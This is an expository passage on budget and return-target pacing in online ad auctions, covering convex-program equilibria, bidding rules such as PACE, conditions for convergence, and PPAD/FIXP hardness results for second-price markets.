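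Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2018), in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*, showed that one optimization problem gives the equilibrium for any number of advertisers and items. It is a version of the Eisenberg-Gale program, which economists have used since 1959 to study markets where buyers with fixed budgets share divisible goods:

$$\max_{x,\delta,u}\ \sum_i \big(B_i\log u_i-\delta_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\le\sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij}+\delta_i,\qquad \sum_i x_{ij}\le 1,\qquad x,\delta\ge 0.$$

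Here $x_{ij}$ is the share of item $j$ that goes to advertiser $i$, $\delta_i$ is the money the advertiser keeps, and $u_i$ is the value it receives plus that money. The program is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and standard software finds it quickly.

In the example, neither bidder keeps any money, so the problem is to choose A's share $x$ to maximize $4\log(10x)+3\log(8(1-x))$. Setting the slope to zero gives $4/x=3/(1-x)$, or $x=4/7$. The multipliers are $B_i/u_i$, or $4/(40/7)=0.7$ for A and $3/(24/7)=0.875$ for B. The price of 7 is the item's shadow price, the rate at which the objective would grow if there were slightly more of the item to sell.

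The equilibrium multipliers are also unique, by a short argument from Conitzer and colleagues. Take any two sets of multipliers that keep every advertiser within budget, and give each advertiser the higher of its two. Its bid is then the same as in one of the original sets, and its rivals bid at least as much as they did there, so it wins no more than it did there, at the same price per item, and stays within budget. Repeating this leads to a single set that is highest for every advertiser at once. In any other set that respects the budgets, the advertisers with lower multipliers together win no more than in the highest set and pay less, so at least one has money left over while its multiplier is below 1. Only the highest set can therefore be an equilibrium, and it also brings the seller the most revenue of any set that respects the budgets. Tied items can be divided in different ways, but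 prices and the value each advertiser gets stay the same.

This argument breaks down under second-price rules. There, an advertiser whose rivals bid more may win nothing extra and still go over budget.

A second form of the program makes it clearer why feedback should work. In their September 2026 paper on pacing in general mechanisms, Afiouni and Kroer write it as a minimization over the multipliers alone, which for single items is

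$$\min_{0<m\le 1}\ \sum_j\max_i m_i v_{ij}-\sum_i B_i\log m_i.$$

The first term is what the seller would collect at those multipliers if every item sold in full. In the example, if both bids equal $p$, the function is $p-7\log p$ plus a constant, which is smallest at $p=7$. Suppose each agent adjusts the logarithm of its multiplier. Away from ties, the function's slope in agent $i$'s direction is that agent's spending minus its budget. An agent that bids less when it overspends and more when it underspends therefore moves downhill, and it needs no information about the function to do so. All the agents are moving downhill on the same function, which has only one minimum.

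Small changes in the inputs also cause only small changes in a first-price equilibrium. If one advertiser's budget rises by 10%, no multiplier falls and none rises by more than 10%. Raising A's budget from 4 to 4.40 dollars raises the price to 7.40 dollars and both multipliers by 5.7%. Under second-price rules, a small budget change can cause a disproportionately large change in revenue.

### How ties trap a simple rule

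In the example, the surface has a crease where the two bids tie, and its lowest point lies on that crease. The whole of an actual ad slot goes to the higher bidder, so near equilibrium a tiny difference in bids moves all the spending from one advertiser to the other.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) studied a very simple rule in *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions*. At the end of each day, an agent lowers its multiplier by a small fixed percentage if it ran out of money, and otherwise raises it by the same percentage, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose A and B follow this rule in steps of 1%, and their bids have climbed to about 4 dollars for the day's supply.

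| | A's bid | B's bid | A's share | B's share | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd days | 4.02 | 3.98 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 4.02 |
| Even days | 3.98 | 4.02 | 25% | 75% | 4.01 |

On odd days A outbids B and wins nearly everything before its 4 dollars run out. It then lowers its bid, while B, which has hardly spent anything, raises its own. On even days B wins until its 3 dollars run out and A picks up the remaining quarter. B then lowers its bid and A raises its own. Neither bid gets much above 4, although the equilibrium price is 7 and each advertiser has money left over every other day. Borgs and colleagues' example has the same flaw, with two advertisers stuck at 50 cents for impressions worth a dollar to each.

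Their solution is to add noise. For every search, the auction multiplies each bid by a random factor $e^{-\eta}$, with $\eta$ drawn evenly between 0 and a small number $\delta$. The highest altered bid wins, and the winner pays its original bid. With $\delta=0.1$, the value in most of their simulations, a bidder who bids 1% more than its rival wins about 60% of the searches instead of all of them. At bids near 4 dollars, A then spends about 2.40 dollars and B about 1.60. Neither runs out of budget, so both keep raising their bids until A bids about 7.02 and B about 6.97. At those bids, A wins 57% of the searches and both budgets last almost exactly to the end of the day.

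Borgs and colleagues proved that this works in any first-price market with one slot per keyword, if the steps are small enough relative to the noise. After a finite number of days, no agent runs out of budget more than a chosen fraction of the day early. Each agent also either spends nearly its whole budget or bids nearly its full value. As the noise and that fraction shrink, prices approach the unique equilibrium.

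Part of the proof uses the market's structure to show that the earliest time at which any agent runs out of money moves later every day. The agent that runs out first lowers its bids by one step, and its rivals lower theirs by at most that much. If every agent lowered its bids by one step, the first agent's rate of spending would fall by exactly one step, because spending scales with bids. A rival that lowers its bids by less, or raises them, can only take slots from that agent and reduce its spending further.

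The last part of that reasoning is false under second-price rules, and Borgs and colleagues say their technique fails there. They conjectured that the noisy rule converges anyway and supported this with simulations. In 150 random markets with 10 bidders and 5 keywords, noise made convergence much more likely in both formats. Revenue and total value were also higher in 79% to 97% of cases, though only by 1.5% to 5% on average. My two-advertiser market loses over 40% of its revenue, so it exaggerates the usual loss from this kind of cycling.

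### PACE

A later rule needs neither noise nor a choice of step size. Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, call it PACE, for "Pace According to Current Estimated Utility". It works on single auctions instead of days:

1. Each agent bids its value times its current multiplier.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.
3. Each agent updates the average value it has won per auction so far, counting a loss as zero.
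4. Each agent sets its next multiplier to its budget per auction divided by that average, or to 1 if the result is higher.

Suppose every auction sells one whole slot, worth 10 dollars to A and 8 to B, and their budgets are 4 and 3 dollars per auction. If A has won a fraction $f$ of the auctions so far, its average value is $10f$, its multiplier is $4/(10f)$ and its next bid is $4/f$. By the same calculation, B bids $3/(1-f)$. A outbids B exactly when $f$ is below 4/7. Whoever has won less than its equilibrium share therefore wins the next slot, so the shares converge to 4/7 and 3/7, and both bids converge to 7. The tie that trapped the daily rule doesn't prevent convergence here, because after $t$ auctions one more win or loss moves the average by only about $1/t$.

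PACE applies dual averaging, a standard optimization method, to the minimization problem above. Gao and colleagues proved that the multipliers themselves converge, not just their average over time. *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees* (2024) extends the rule to repeated first-price auctions with budgets and proves convergence when slots arrive at random. In that setting, the multipliers are capped at 1 because no advertiser should bid above its value. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) points out that either the platform or the individual agents can run the updates, because only the auction has to happen centrally.

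### Beyond single slots

A search page usually has several ad positions, and a platform may choose the whole layout at once. In their September paper, Afiouni and Kroer show that the convex program still works if the platform picks the feasible allocation with the highest total of scaled bids and charges each buyer its own bid. In the minimization problem, this highest total replaces the sum of highest bids. The equilibrium multipliers are still unique, and PACE-style updates need only the allocation routine that the platform already runs. The theorem requires values that are linear in the allocation and allocations that can be mixed, which a platform can arrange by randomizing. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026) uses this type of program for requests with several slots.

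When an auction sells several ranked positions, an advertiser in equilibrium may prefer a different position at the going prices, which does not happen in the single-item market. An advertiser in the top position pays its own bid per click, so it may prefer a lower position that sells for less per click. In Afiouni and Kroer's simulations, such cases were most common when positions were of similar quality and few advertisers competed for them.

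Afiouni and Kroer also extend the daily rule of Borgs and colleagues, including its noise, to any mechanism whose payments meet two conditions. Higher rival bids must never raise an agent's payment, and scaling up all bids must multiply every payment by at least a fixed power of the scaling factor. In simulated markets with 10 to 30 buyers, average overspending fell below 10% of budget in at most a quarter of the time the theorem allows. When payments are guaranteed to respond only to the agent's own bid, and not to a common scaling, Afiouni and Kroer can prove only a weaker result. If multipliers are adjusted in proportion to overspending, agents meet their budgets on average and the fraction of rounds in which they hold back unnecessarily shrinks toward zero, but the multipliers may never settle.

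All of these results assume that the agents follow the pacing rule. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies first-price auctions in which utility maximizers choose whatever multiplier benefits them most. Even with two bidders and two items, there may be no pair of multipliers at which neither bidder would gain by changing their own. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known or expected. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness result, because in a pacing equilibrium the budget determines the multiplier, regardless of the bidder's profit.

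How much this matters depends on how tight budgets are. In Conitzer and colleagues' simulations, almost every bidder was short of money, and with six or more bidders the gain from switching to another multiplier was usually near zero. When they doubled all the budgets, bidders with more money to spare tended to have more to gain from switching. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' game has no budgets. The first-price results are therefore most secure for advertisers who are short of budget or don't care about leftover money.

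### Second-price auctions and strong monotonicity

Balseiro and Gur (2019) proved the first convergence theorem for second-price auctions in which every agent uses the budget rule from the first section, bidding $v/(1+\mu)$ and raising $\mu$ after overspending. Let $G_i(\mu)$ be agent $i$'s expected spending per auction when the agents' shadow prices are $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n)$. Their key assumption is strong monotonicity: there is a number $\lambda>0$ such that for any two combinations $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

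$$\sum_i(\mu_i-\mu_i')\big(G_i(\mu')-G_i(\mu)\big)\ \ge\ \lambda\sum_i(\mu_i-\mu_i')^2.$$

A higher shadow price means a lower bid, so the inequality requires that when some agents raise their bids and others lower theirs, their spending changes, on balance, in the same direction as their bids and by at least a minimum amount.

The inequality is easy to violate. Suppose advertiser 1 wins every slot and advertiser 2's bid sets every price. If advertiser 2 bids slightly more, it still wins and spends nothing, so the left side is zero while the right side is positive. If advertiser 1 also bids slightly less, its spending still rises because it pays advertiser 2's higher bid, and the left side becomes negative.

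Chen, Kroer and Kumar (2021), in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions*, describe the theorem's assumptions as "fairly stringent". They also show that some assumption is needed, because no rule can reach an approximate equilibrium quickly in every second-price market unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Gao and colleagues add that the theorem guarantees convergence only on average over time, gives no rate of convergence, and requires the agents' step sizes to be compatible with one another. The more serious problem is that the inequality applies to the whole spend map at once, and it is hard to tell which kinds of market satisfy it.

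### Price effect and displacement effect

Afiouni and Kroer's November 2026 paper replaces strong monotonicity with a condition that has an economic interpretation. It starts with a fluid market, an idealized market with so many different slots that each one is negligible, ties at a positive price never matter, and spending changes smoothly with the multipliers.

Suppose rival $k$ raises all its bids by 1%. Advertiser $i$ feels this in two ways. On the slots that $i$ wins with $k$ as runner-up, the price goes up by 1%. This is the price effect, and its size is $P_{ik}$, the amount $i$ spends on those slots. On slots where the two were almost tied, $k$ now overtakes $i$, and $i$ stops paying for them. This is the displacement effect, and its size $D_{ik}$ depends on how much spending sits on such near ties. For changes in the logarithms of the multipliers, the derivatives of $i$'s spending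 are

$$J_{ik}=P_{ik}-D_{ik}\quad(k\ne i),\qquad J_{ii}=\sum_{k\ne i}D_{ik}.$$

The second formula has no price term because an agent's own bid does not affect what it pays. Raising its bid only wins the agent the auctions it would otherwise have narrowly lost.

Own-spend dominance is the condition that an agent's spending responds more to its own multiplier than to all its rivals' multipliers together:

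$$J_{ii}>\sum_{k\ne i}|J_{ik}|.$$

Suppose an advertiser spends 100 dollars a day and has two rivals, X and Y. The table shows how much its spending changes, in cents, when one rival bids 1% more.

| Rival | Price effect | Displacement effect | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +60 | −45 | +15 |
| Y | +40 | −10 | +30 |

If the advertiser bids 1% more, it spends 45 + 10 = 55 cents more. Its rivals together can move its spending by at most 15 + 30 = 45 cents, so own-spend dominance holds. If Y were never in a near tie with the advertiser, the advertiser's own effect would be 45 cents and its rivals' effect would be 55 cents, so the condition would fail.

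The scaling property turns this into a simple test. Since spending scales with bids, all of an agent's derivatives add up to its total spending $S_i$, which in the table is 55 + 15 + 30 = 100. Write $C_i$ for the sum of the positive net effects. A little algebra then gives

$$J_{ii}-\sum_{k\ne i}|J_{ik}|=S_i-2C_i.$$

Own-spend dominance therefore holds exactly when the part of the price effect that displacement does not offset is less than half of the advertiser's spending. The advertiser in the table meets this condition, with 45 out of 100. Displacement by one rival cannot offset another rival's price effect. The condition can still hold when some rivals raise the advertiser's prices without ever displacing it from a slot, as long as those rivals account for less than half of its spending.

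In a first-price auction, the price effect of rivals is zero, so the left side of the equation equals $S_i$ and every advertiser that spends anything passes.

The clearest failure occurs when an advertiser wins by a wide margin. Suppose it values every slot at 10 dollars, its only rival bids 4 on each, and its budget allows 3 per slot. Cutting its multiplier from 1 to 0.41 doesn't reduce its spending, and just below 0.4 it loses every slot. While it keeps winning, a 10% increase in the rival's bids raises its spending by 10%, so its spending depends on the rival's controller and not on its own. Having many bidders doesn't necessarily help, because a hundred more advertisers bidding 2 dollars would change nothing.

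### Three convergence theorems

The theorems need a stronger form of the condition, in which the rivals' combined effect is at most $1-\gamma$ times the agent's own effect for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Afiouni and Kroer first let every agent repeatedly jump to its best response, the highest multiplier it can afford given its rivals' current ones. When rivals' moves change a budget-bound agent's spending, the agent has to cancel out that change. It can do so with a smaller move than theirs because its own multiplier has a stronger effect on its spending. If no rival's log multiplier changes by more than $d$, the agent's reply changes by at most $(1-\gamma)d$. The largest distance from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by at most $1-\gamma$ every round, so there can be only one equilibrium and the agents converge to it from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.2$, ten rounds remove at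 least 89% of the initial distance. The result also holds when agents update at different times, and it requires own-spend dominance only at combinations of multipliers where an agent spends exactly its budget.

Real controllers take small steps instead of jumping. In the second theorem each agent changes its log multiplier $\beta_i=\log m_i$ in proportion to its overspending,

$$\beta_i\ \leftarrow\ \beta_i-\eta_i\,\big(S_i(\beta)-B_i\big),$$

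and stays within the range that could contain an equilibrium. This is dual descent, a method that searches for the right shadow price by moving against the constraint's error. The distance to equilibrium again shrinks by a fixed factor per step, provided that no step size exceeds 1 divided by the largest value of $J_{ii}$. Own-spend dominance now has to hold throughout the range, because the multipliers pass through many combinations at which budgets are not exactly spent.

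An agent that updates after each auction observes only its latest payment, which is a noisy estimate of its expected spending. The third theorem shows that in this case the multipliers still converge to the unique equilibrium with probability 1, provided the slots are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. They must shrink slowly enough that the agents can still travel any distance but fast enough for the noise to average out, for example in proportion to $1/t$. The theorem does not establish how quickly the multipliers converge. A platform that expects its market to change would also not want its steps to shrink to zero, and with steps of constant size the multipliers would keep fluctuating around the equilibrium.

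In a market with a finite number of slots, an agent's spending jumps whenever a slot goes to a different agent, and between jumps its own multiplier has no effect. Own-spend dominance therefore fails at almost every combination of multipliers. Afiouni and Kroer get around this by comparing the finite market with a fluid one that satisfies the condition. If the slots are random draws from the fluid market, the difference in spending between the two markets shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of slots. Best responses in the finite market are then close to the fluid equilibrium, and scaling all multipliers down by a common factor brings every agent back within budget. This gives an approximate equilibrium, which the agents can reach without knowing the fluid market.

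### Where the guarantees stop

The theorems assume that each agent's spending target is fixed and that the supply of slots is stationary. In practice, platforms revise spending plans during the day, campaigns start and stop, and demand varies with the time of day. A fast controller might track an equilibrium that drifts slowly, but these theorems do not prove it.

Own-spend dominance is also a sufficient condition, so markets without it may still settle, but Afiouni and Kroer leave open what happens when it fails. They warn that pacing could become unstable where an advertiser keeps winning by a large margin at prices set by much weaker rivals. In one model of how values vary between impressions, they show that having enough rivals with comparable bids on every type of slot rules this out. A platform could investigate whether real markets have such competition by using its own records of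 the two highest bids in each auction.

Return-on-spend targets are a larger gap, because they lack two of the regularities that the proofs rely on. Doubling everyone's bids doubles every payment but leaves the value each advertiser receives unchanged, so the slack in a return target does not scale with bids the way spending does. The slack also rises and then falls as an agent raises its own multiplier, peaking at a multiplier of 1. The second-price theorems therefore do not apply to agents with a target cost per conversion or a target return.

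## The view that no general method can compute the equilibrium

The convergence theorems for second-price markets need special conditions, and a better bidding rule probably could not drop all such conditions and still reach equilibrium quickly. Complexity theorists have proved that no rule can quickly bring every second-price market to equilibrium unless there is a fast way to find a Nash equilibrium of any two-player game, and decades of attempts have not found one.

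### Problems that always have a solution

Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists and the task is to find it. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* proves that finding a pacing equilibrium under budgets is also PPAD-complete.

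Part of that proof explains why the equilibrium exists and why finding it can take so long. Suppose there are three agents, and nearly tied bidders share a slot so that spending changes smoothly with the multipliers. For any fixed proportions between the three multipliers, say 5 : 3 : 2, we scale all three up from zero until one agent either spends its whole budget or reaches a multiplier of 1. Each set of proportions corresponds to a point in a triangle, and we colour that point according to which agent stopped the scaling.

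If we divide the triangle into a fine grid of small triangles, Sperner's lemma guarantees that at least one of them has corners in all three colours. At each corner of that small triangle, a different agent has reached its limit. The corners are so close together that all three agents are near their limits everywhere inside it, so any point in it is an approximate equilibrium.

One can find it by entering the grid from the edge and following a trail from one small triangle to the next. The trail always ends, but it may pass through an enormous number of triangles first. PPAD is the class of problems one can solve by following such a trail.

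### From computing to learning

Suppose some bidding rule brought every second-price market of size $n$ close to equilibrium within, say, $n^3$ rounds. A programmer could then take any market's values and budgets, simulate agents that follow the rule, and read off the final multipliers. This would be a fast way to solve a PPAD-complete problem, so if no fast way exists, the bidding rule can't exist either.

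The argument applies to trained neural policies as well as to simple controllers, because a computer can simulate both. If a designer retrains the policy for each new market, the training counts towards the running time. Central coordination doesn't help, since the computer running the simulation already has every value and budget.

Chen, Kroer and Kumar's theorem therefore means that the noisy daily rule of Borgs and colleagues can't converge quickly in every second-price market, because the approximate equilibrium in the theorem allows nearly tied slots to be divided the way the noise divides them. The theorem also applies to Balseiro and Gur's budget rule. The simulations in which noise helped don't contradict it, because they used small random markets, while the theorem concerns the worst cases as markets grow.

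The main reply to the hardness results is that they imply only that every fast rule fails in some market. Those failures could be rare, and different rules could fail in different markets. Slow convergence also remains possible, though a rule that takes too long is of no use to an advertiser. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) cites work by Chen, Morgenstern and Yang that proves convergence when values are spread out enough, instead of concentrated on a few possibilities.

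### How bids carry out a computation

Proving hardness requires building markets whose equilibria encode the answer to a problem already known to be hard. Chen and Li (2025), in *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, explain the idea with a NOT gate, a logic-circuit element that turns true into false and vice versa.

A multiplier of 1 stands for true and a multiplier of 1/2 for false. The gate has an input advertiser U, an output advertiser V with a budget of 100.7, and an advertiser R whose budget of 1,000 is more than it could spend.

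| | Value to V | Value to rival |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 200 | 100 (R) |
| Slot 2 | 1,000 | 1 (U) |

R always has a multiplier of 1, so it bids 100 on slot 1. V's multiplier must be at least 1/2, because with a lower one V would lose slot 1 and could not spend its budget, which is required in equilibrium. V therefore bids at least 500 on slot 2, always wins it, and pays U's bid, which equals U's multiplier.

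- If U's multiplier is 1/2, V pays at most 100.5 for both slots. It has money left over, so its multiplier must be 1.
- If U's multiplier is 1, both slots together would cost 101, which V can't afford. Its multiplier must be exactly 1/2, where it ties with R and takes 99.7% of slot 1.

V's multiplier is therefore low when U's is high, and vice versa. U's multiplier affects V's through the price of slot 2, and V's budget sets the threshold between a high and a low price.

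Other gates work the same way. With input signals from two advertisers and a budget of 101.25, V's multiplier is 1 only if both inputs are 1/2. This is a NOR gate, and NOR gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

The difficulty comes from loops. Suppose U feeds V, V feeds a third advertiser W, and W feeds U, each through a NOT gate. No assignment of true and false is consistent, and in the only equilibrium all three multipliers are 0.7, which represents neither true nor false. Chen and Li use a gate with two outputs to keep such in-between values from spreading through the circuit. The gate sends the same signal to two advertisers with budgets of 100.6 and 100.8, and at least one of their multipliers is then exactly 1/2 or 1, whatever the signal. Finding consistent values for a large circuit with loops and these three kinds of gate is PPAD-complete, so finding the equilibrium of the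 corresponding market is at least as hard.

The convex program for first-price budget pacing implies that the result does not apply there, and the NOT gate shows why. In a first-price auction, V would pay its own bid for slot 2, so there would be no wire. Even under second-price rules, the wire requires the wide-margin pattern that own-spend dominance limits.

### How much error the hardness survives

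An advertising market does not need to be in exact equilibrium, so it matters whether an approximate equilibrium is easier to find. Let $\gamma$ be the largest share of its budget that an agent may leave unspent while its multiplier is below 1. The equilibrium is exact when $\gamma=0$.

Chen, Kroer and Kumar proved hardness only for errors that shrink as the market grows, so a fixed error of 10% might still have been easy to reach. The NOT gate above also fails at a 10% error. When it should output true, V has only about 0.2 of its 100.7 left over, so a tolerance of 0.2% is enough to let its multiplier stay below 1. Chen and Li chose better numbers that make the gates work for every $\gamma$ below 1/3, even when each advertiser bids on at most four slots.

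Liu extended the result to every $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, an agent can keep any multiplier as long as it spends at least 1% of its budget, yet finding such a state is still PPAD-hard in the worst case. At $\gamma=1$ the problem is trivial, because all agents could bid zero.

That result required a new kind of wire. When the tolerance is very loose, the multiplier that stands for false has to be close to zero. V might then lose slot 2 to U, and U would pay a price set by V, so the signal would run backwards. Liu replaces the single slot with many small ones, each worth to V a fixed fraction of the one before. When V's multiplier is high, V's payments still add up to exactly U's multiplier, and when V's multiplier is low, U pays very little for the slots U wins.

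The same threshold holds for throttling, in which the agent controls its budget by keeping its bids fixed and entering only a random share of the auctions. Switching methods therefore doesn't avoid the problem. In both cases, only the condition on unspent money may be met approximately. Liu requires every budget limit to hold exactly.

### Return targets and shopping ads

For agents with return-on-spend targets, Li and Tang proved that even an approximate equilibrium with a small fixed error is PPAD-hard to find. Their proof also builds circuits from the bids of runners-up. These circuits carry signals through slack, the value a winner has to spare above its target. A higher price reduces the slack, so the winner's agent has to give up purchases elsewhere. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) contains a similar theorem for agents with a target cost per conversion.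 Yang and colleagues use Li and Tang's result to prove that the agents in a market cannot in general all achieve low regret.

All these constructions need many separate auctions, each carrying one signal. A single auction can be just as hard if sellers enter several products in it. For example, a phone seller on a shopping site may want to show five models for the same search. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this as one ranking of all products by bid. For each click on a displayed product, its seller pays the next lower bid from a different seller, so a seller never competes with itself. The paper proves that an equilibrium always exists for sellers with return targets.

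Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, prove that finding the equilibrium in a generalized second price (GSP) auction is PPAD-hard for every error below 1, with budgets or with return targets. Their proof uses the ban on self-competition. Suppose a seller enters 20 identical products at a bid of 10 each, and the highest bid from anyone else is 6. That bid sets all 20 prices, so if it rises to 7, the seller's payment goes from 120 to 140. This lets a small change in one multiplier outweigh the noise from every other product in the ranking.

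Computing the equilibrium is hard even when the page has room for every product and all positions get the same number of clicks. Each seller then receives the same value under any ranking, so only payments can change.

### Exact equilibria and irrational multipliers

A market with three slots and two advertisers with return targets can illustrate a further problem with exact equilibria. Values are scaled so that each agent's payment must not exceed its value, and multipliers can be at most 4.

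| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each advertiser gets one slot for free and uses the slack to bid for slot 3. If one of them won all of slot 3, the other would still have slack and would raise its bid until the winner could no longer afford the price. They must therefore tie and share the slot. Let $x$ be advertiser 1's share and $p$ the price. Each advertiser has to pay exactly what its slots are worth to it:

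$$1+2x=px,\qquad 1+(1-x)=p(1-x).$$

Eliminating $p$ gives $x^2+x=1$, so $x=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx 0.618$. The price is about 3.618, and the multipliers are about 1.809 and 3.618. Every value in the market is a whole number, but its only equilibrium is irrational, so no computer can write it exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal.

A second-price market with budgets always has at least one equilibrium with rational values. A budget constraint involves only the money an agent spends on each slot, so those amounts can be the unknowns. Once the order of the bids is known, the conditions are linear with rational coefficients, and such a system has a rational solution if it has any. A return target also involves the agent's share of each slot. The money spent is that share multiplied by the price, and this product of two unknowns makes the conditions nonlinear.

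Such problems belong to FIXP, the class of problems that ask for an exact fixed point (an input that a function returns unchanged) of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum and maximum. If the functions cannot multiply or divide unknowns by one another, the class shrinks to PPAD. A FIXP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, including finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game.

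Two independent papers from November 2026 place exact autobidding equilibria in this category. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (Huang, Liu and Yan, 2026) covers all the second-price settings here except budget pacing. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026) covers three of them with a single technique, which needs only linear gates and a gate that computes $1/(1+\tau x)$ for some fixed $\tau$. With $\tau=1$, feeding the gate's output back to its input gives $x=1/(1+x)$, the same equation as in the three-slot market.

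| Market | Approximate equilibrium | Exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First-price pacing, budgets | Fast | Fast |
| First-price throttling, budgets | Fast | May be irrational |
| Second-price pacing, budgets | PPAD-hard for every $\gamma$ below 1 | PPAD-complete |
| Second-price pacing, return targets | PPAD-hard for a small fixed error | FIXP-complete |
| Second-price throttling, budgets | PPAD-hard for every error below 1 | FIXP-complete |
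| Shopping auction, budgets or return targets | PPAD-hard for every error below 1 | FIXP-complete |

Irrational multipliers are harmless for a platform, since ten decimal places are precise enough. Huang, Liu and Yan also prove a result that matters more to a platform, that finding multipliers within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is also complete for the corresponding approximation class. Multipliers can be far from any exact equilibrium even when every constraint nearly holds, so a platform whose agents all nearly meet their targets can't conclude that their multipliers are nearly right.

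### Choosing among equilibria

In second-price auctions with return targets, every equilibrium delivers at least half of the greatest possible total value. A platform that tries to do better by steering its agents towards a good equilibrium faces a hard problem. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed $\epsilon>0$ it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose total value is within a factor of $2-\epsilon$ of the best equilibrium's. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which is even less likely than a fast method for PPAD.

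The proof combines many copies of a small conflict. Slot X is worth 1 to advertiser 1. Slot Y is worth 0.01 to advertiser 1 and 1 to advertiser 2.

- If X is free, advertiser 1 has a slack of 1. Its agent raises its multiplier until it wins Y as well, at a price of 1, and the two slots together deliver a value of 1.01.
- If a third advertiser's bid pushes the price of X up to 1, advertiser 1 has no slack left. Advertiser 2 wins Y, and the total value is 2.

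A better equilibrium therefore needs high prices on many slots like X at once. Whether the advertisers who could set those prices can all have high multipliers together depends on a network of gates that encodes an NP-hard problem. Finding some equilibrium is trivial in these markets, so the only difficulty is finding a better one. For revenue, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a fixed fraction of the best equilibrium's revenue unless P = NP.

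Anagnostides and colleagues also cover agents whose bids never settle. They consider any sequence of bids that meets the return targets on average and in which an agent raises its multiplier after building up a lot of slack over a long period. It is NP-hard to find such a sequence whose total value is within a factor of about 1.22 of the best. Ordinary agents may still do well in ordinary markets, but a platform can't expect a general-purpose method for finding the best outcome.

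### Small markets

Equilibria are easier to compute when there are few advertisers or few slots. Yan, Wang and Liu found a polynomial-time method for second-price budget pacing with a fixed number of advertisers. *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a fixed number of slots and any number of advertisers.

Their method searches over the highest bid on each slot instead of over multipliers. Suppose the highest bids on two slots are 6 and 4, and an advertiser values the slots at 10 and 5. Its multiplier can't exceed 0.6, or the advertiser would bid more than 6 on the first slot. If the multiplier were lower, the advertiser would win nothing, spend nothing and therefore have to bid its full value. The highest bids on the two slots thus determine every advertiser's multiplier, even with 10,000 advertisers. The method divides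 the possible highest bids into regions within which the order of bids doesn't change, and solves linear programs for each region.

The same method works with any number of slots if they fall into a fixed number of types and each advertiser values all slots of the same type equally. Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that user segments and placements could serve as types, but this is a coarse description of markets in which agents predict a separate value for every impression.

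*GSP Autobidding Equilibria with Few Advertisers or Slots* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time methods for shopping auctions when the number of advertisers or the number of slots is fixed, but the bound on the running time can be very large. With $n$ advertisers and $M$ products, it grows roughly as $M^{n^3}$. For three advertisers with 100 products between them, the bound is about $100^{27}$, or $10^{54}$, steps, although actual running times may be far lower.

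All of these methods also need a central computer that knows every value and budget. A bidding rule that always settled quickly would give a fast algorithm for computing the equilibrium, but a fast algorithm doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists. Even in a market small enough to solve on paper, agents that each adjust their own multiplier may never reach the equilibrium.

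## The view that common bidding rules cycle or become chaotic

Some markets have an equilibrium that can be worked out by hand, yet ordinary controllers never reach it. Paes Leme and colleagues found such a market, with three advertisers and three slots, where the bids cycle. Their agents have return-on-spend targets, which the convergence theorems for second-price auctions do not cover. Later work found similar cycles with budgets, and also chaos, in which a tiny difference in the starting bids eventually produces completely different bids.

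### Every controller moving at once

Paes Leme and colleagues take the feedback rule from the first section and apply it to all agents at the same time. With values divided by the targets, agent $i$'s slack $U_i$ is the value it wins minus what it pays, and

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=U_i(m_1,\dots,m_n)\quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

The system is at rest when every slack is zero. The length of a time unit in hours or days depends on how strongly a platform sets its controllers to react.

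The theorems mostly concern a smooth version of the market, in which each value is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Ties then don't matter, and slack changes smoothly with the multipliers. When an agent's multiplier is above 1, raising it always reduces that agent's slack. This effect is stabilizing, so any instability has to come from the agents' effects on one another.

### Two advertisers

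Two agents always settle in the smooth version, as long as their multipliers stay bounded. The pair $(m_1,m_2)$ moves like a point in a plane, and its position alone determines its direction, so its path can't cross itself. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, the point must then approach an equilibrium, circle towards a closed loop, or follow a chain of equilibria and the paths between them.

Damping rules out every long-run outcome except a single equilibrium. It shrinks the area of any region of starting points as those points move. The area inside a closed loop would have to stay constant, so no loop can exist.

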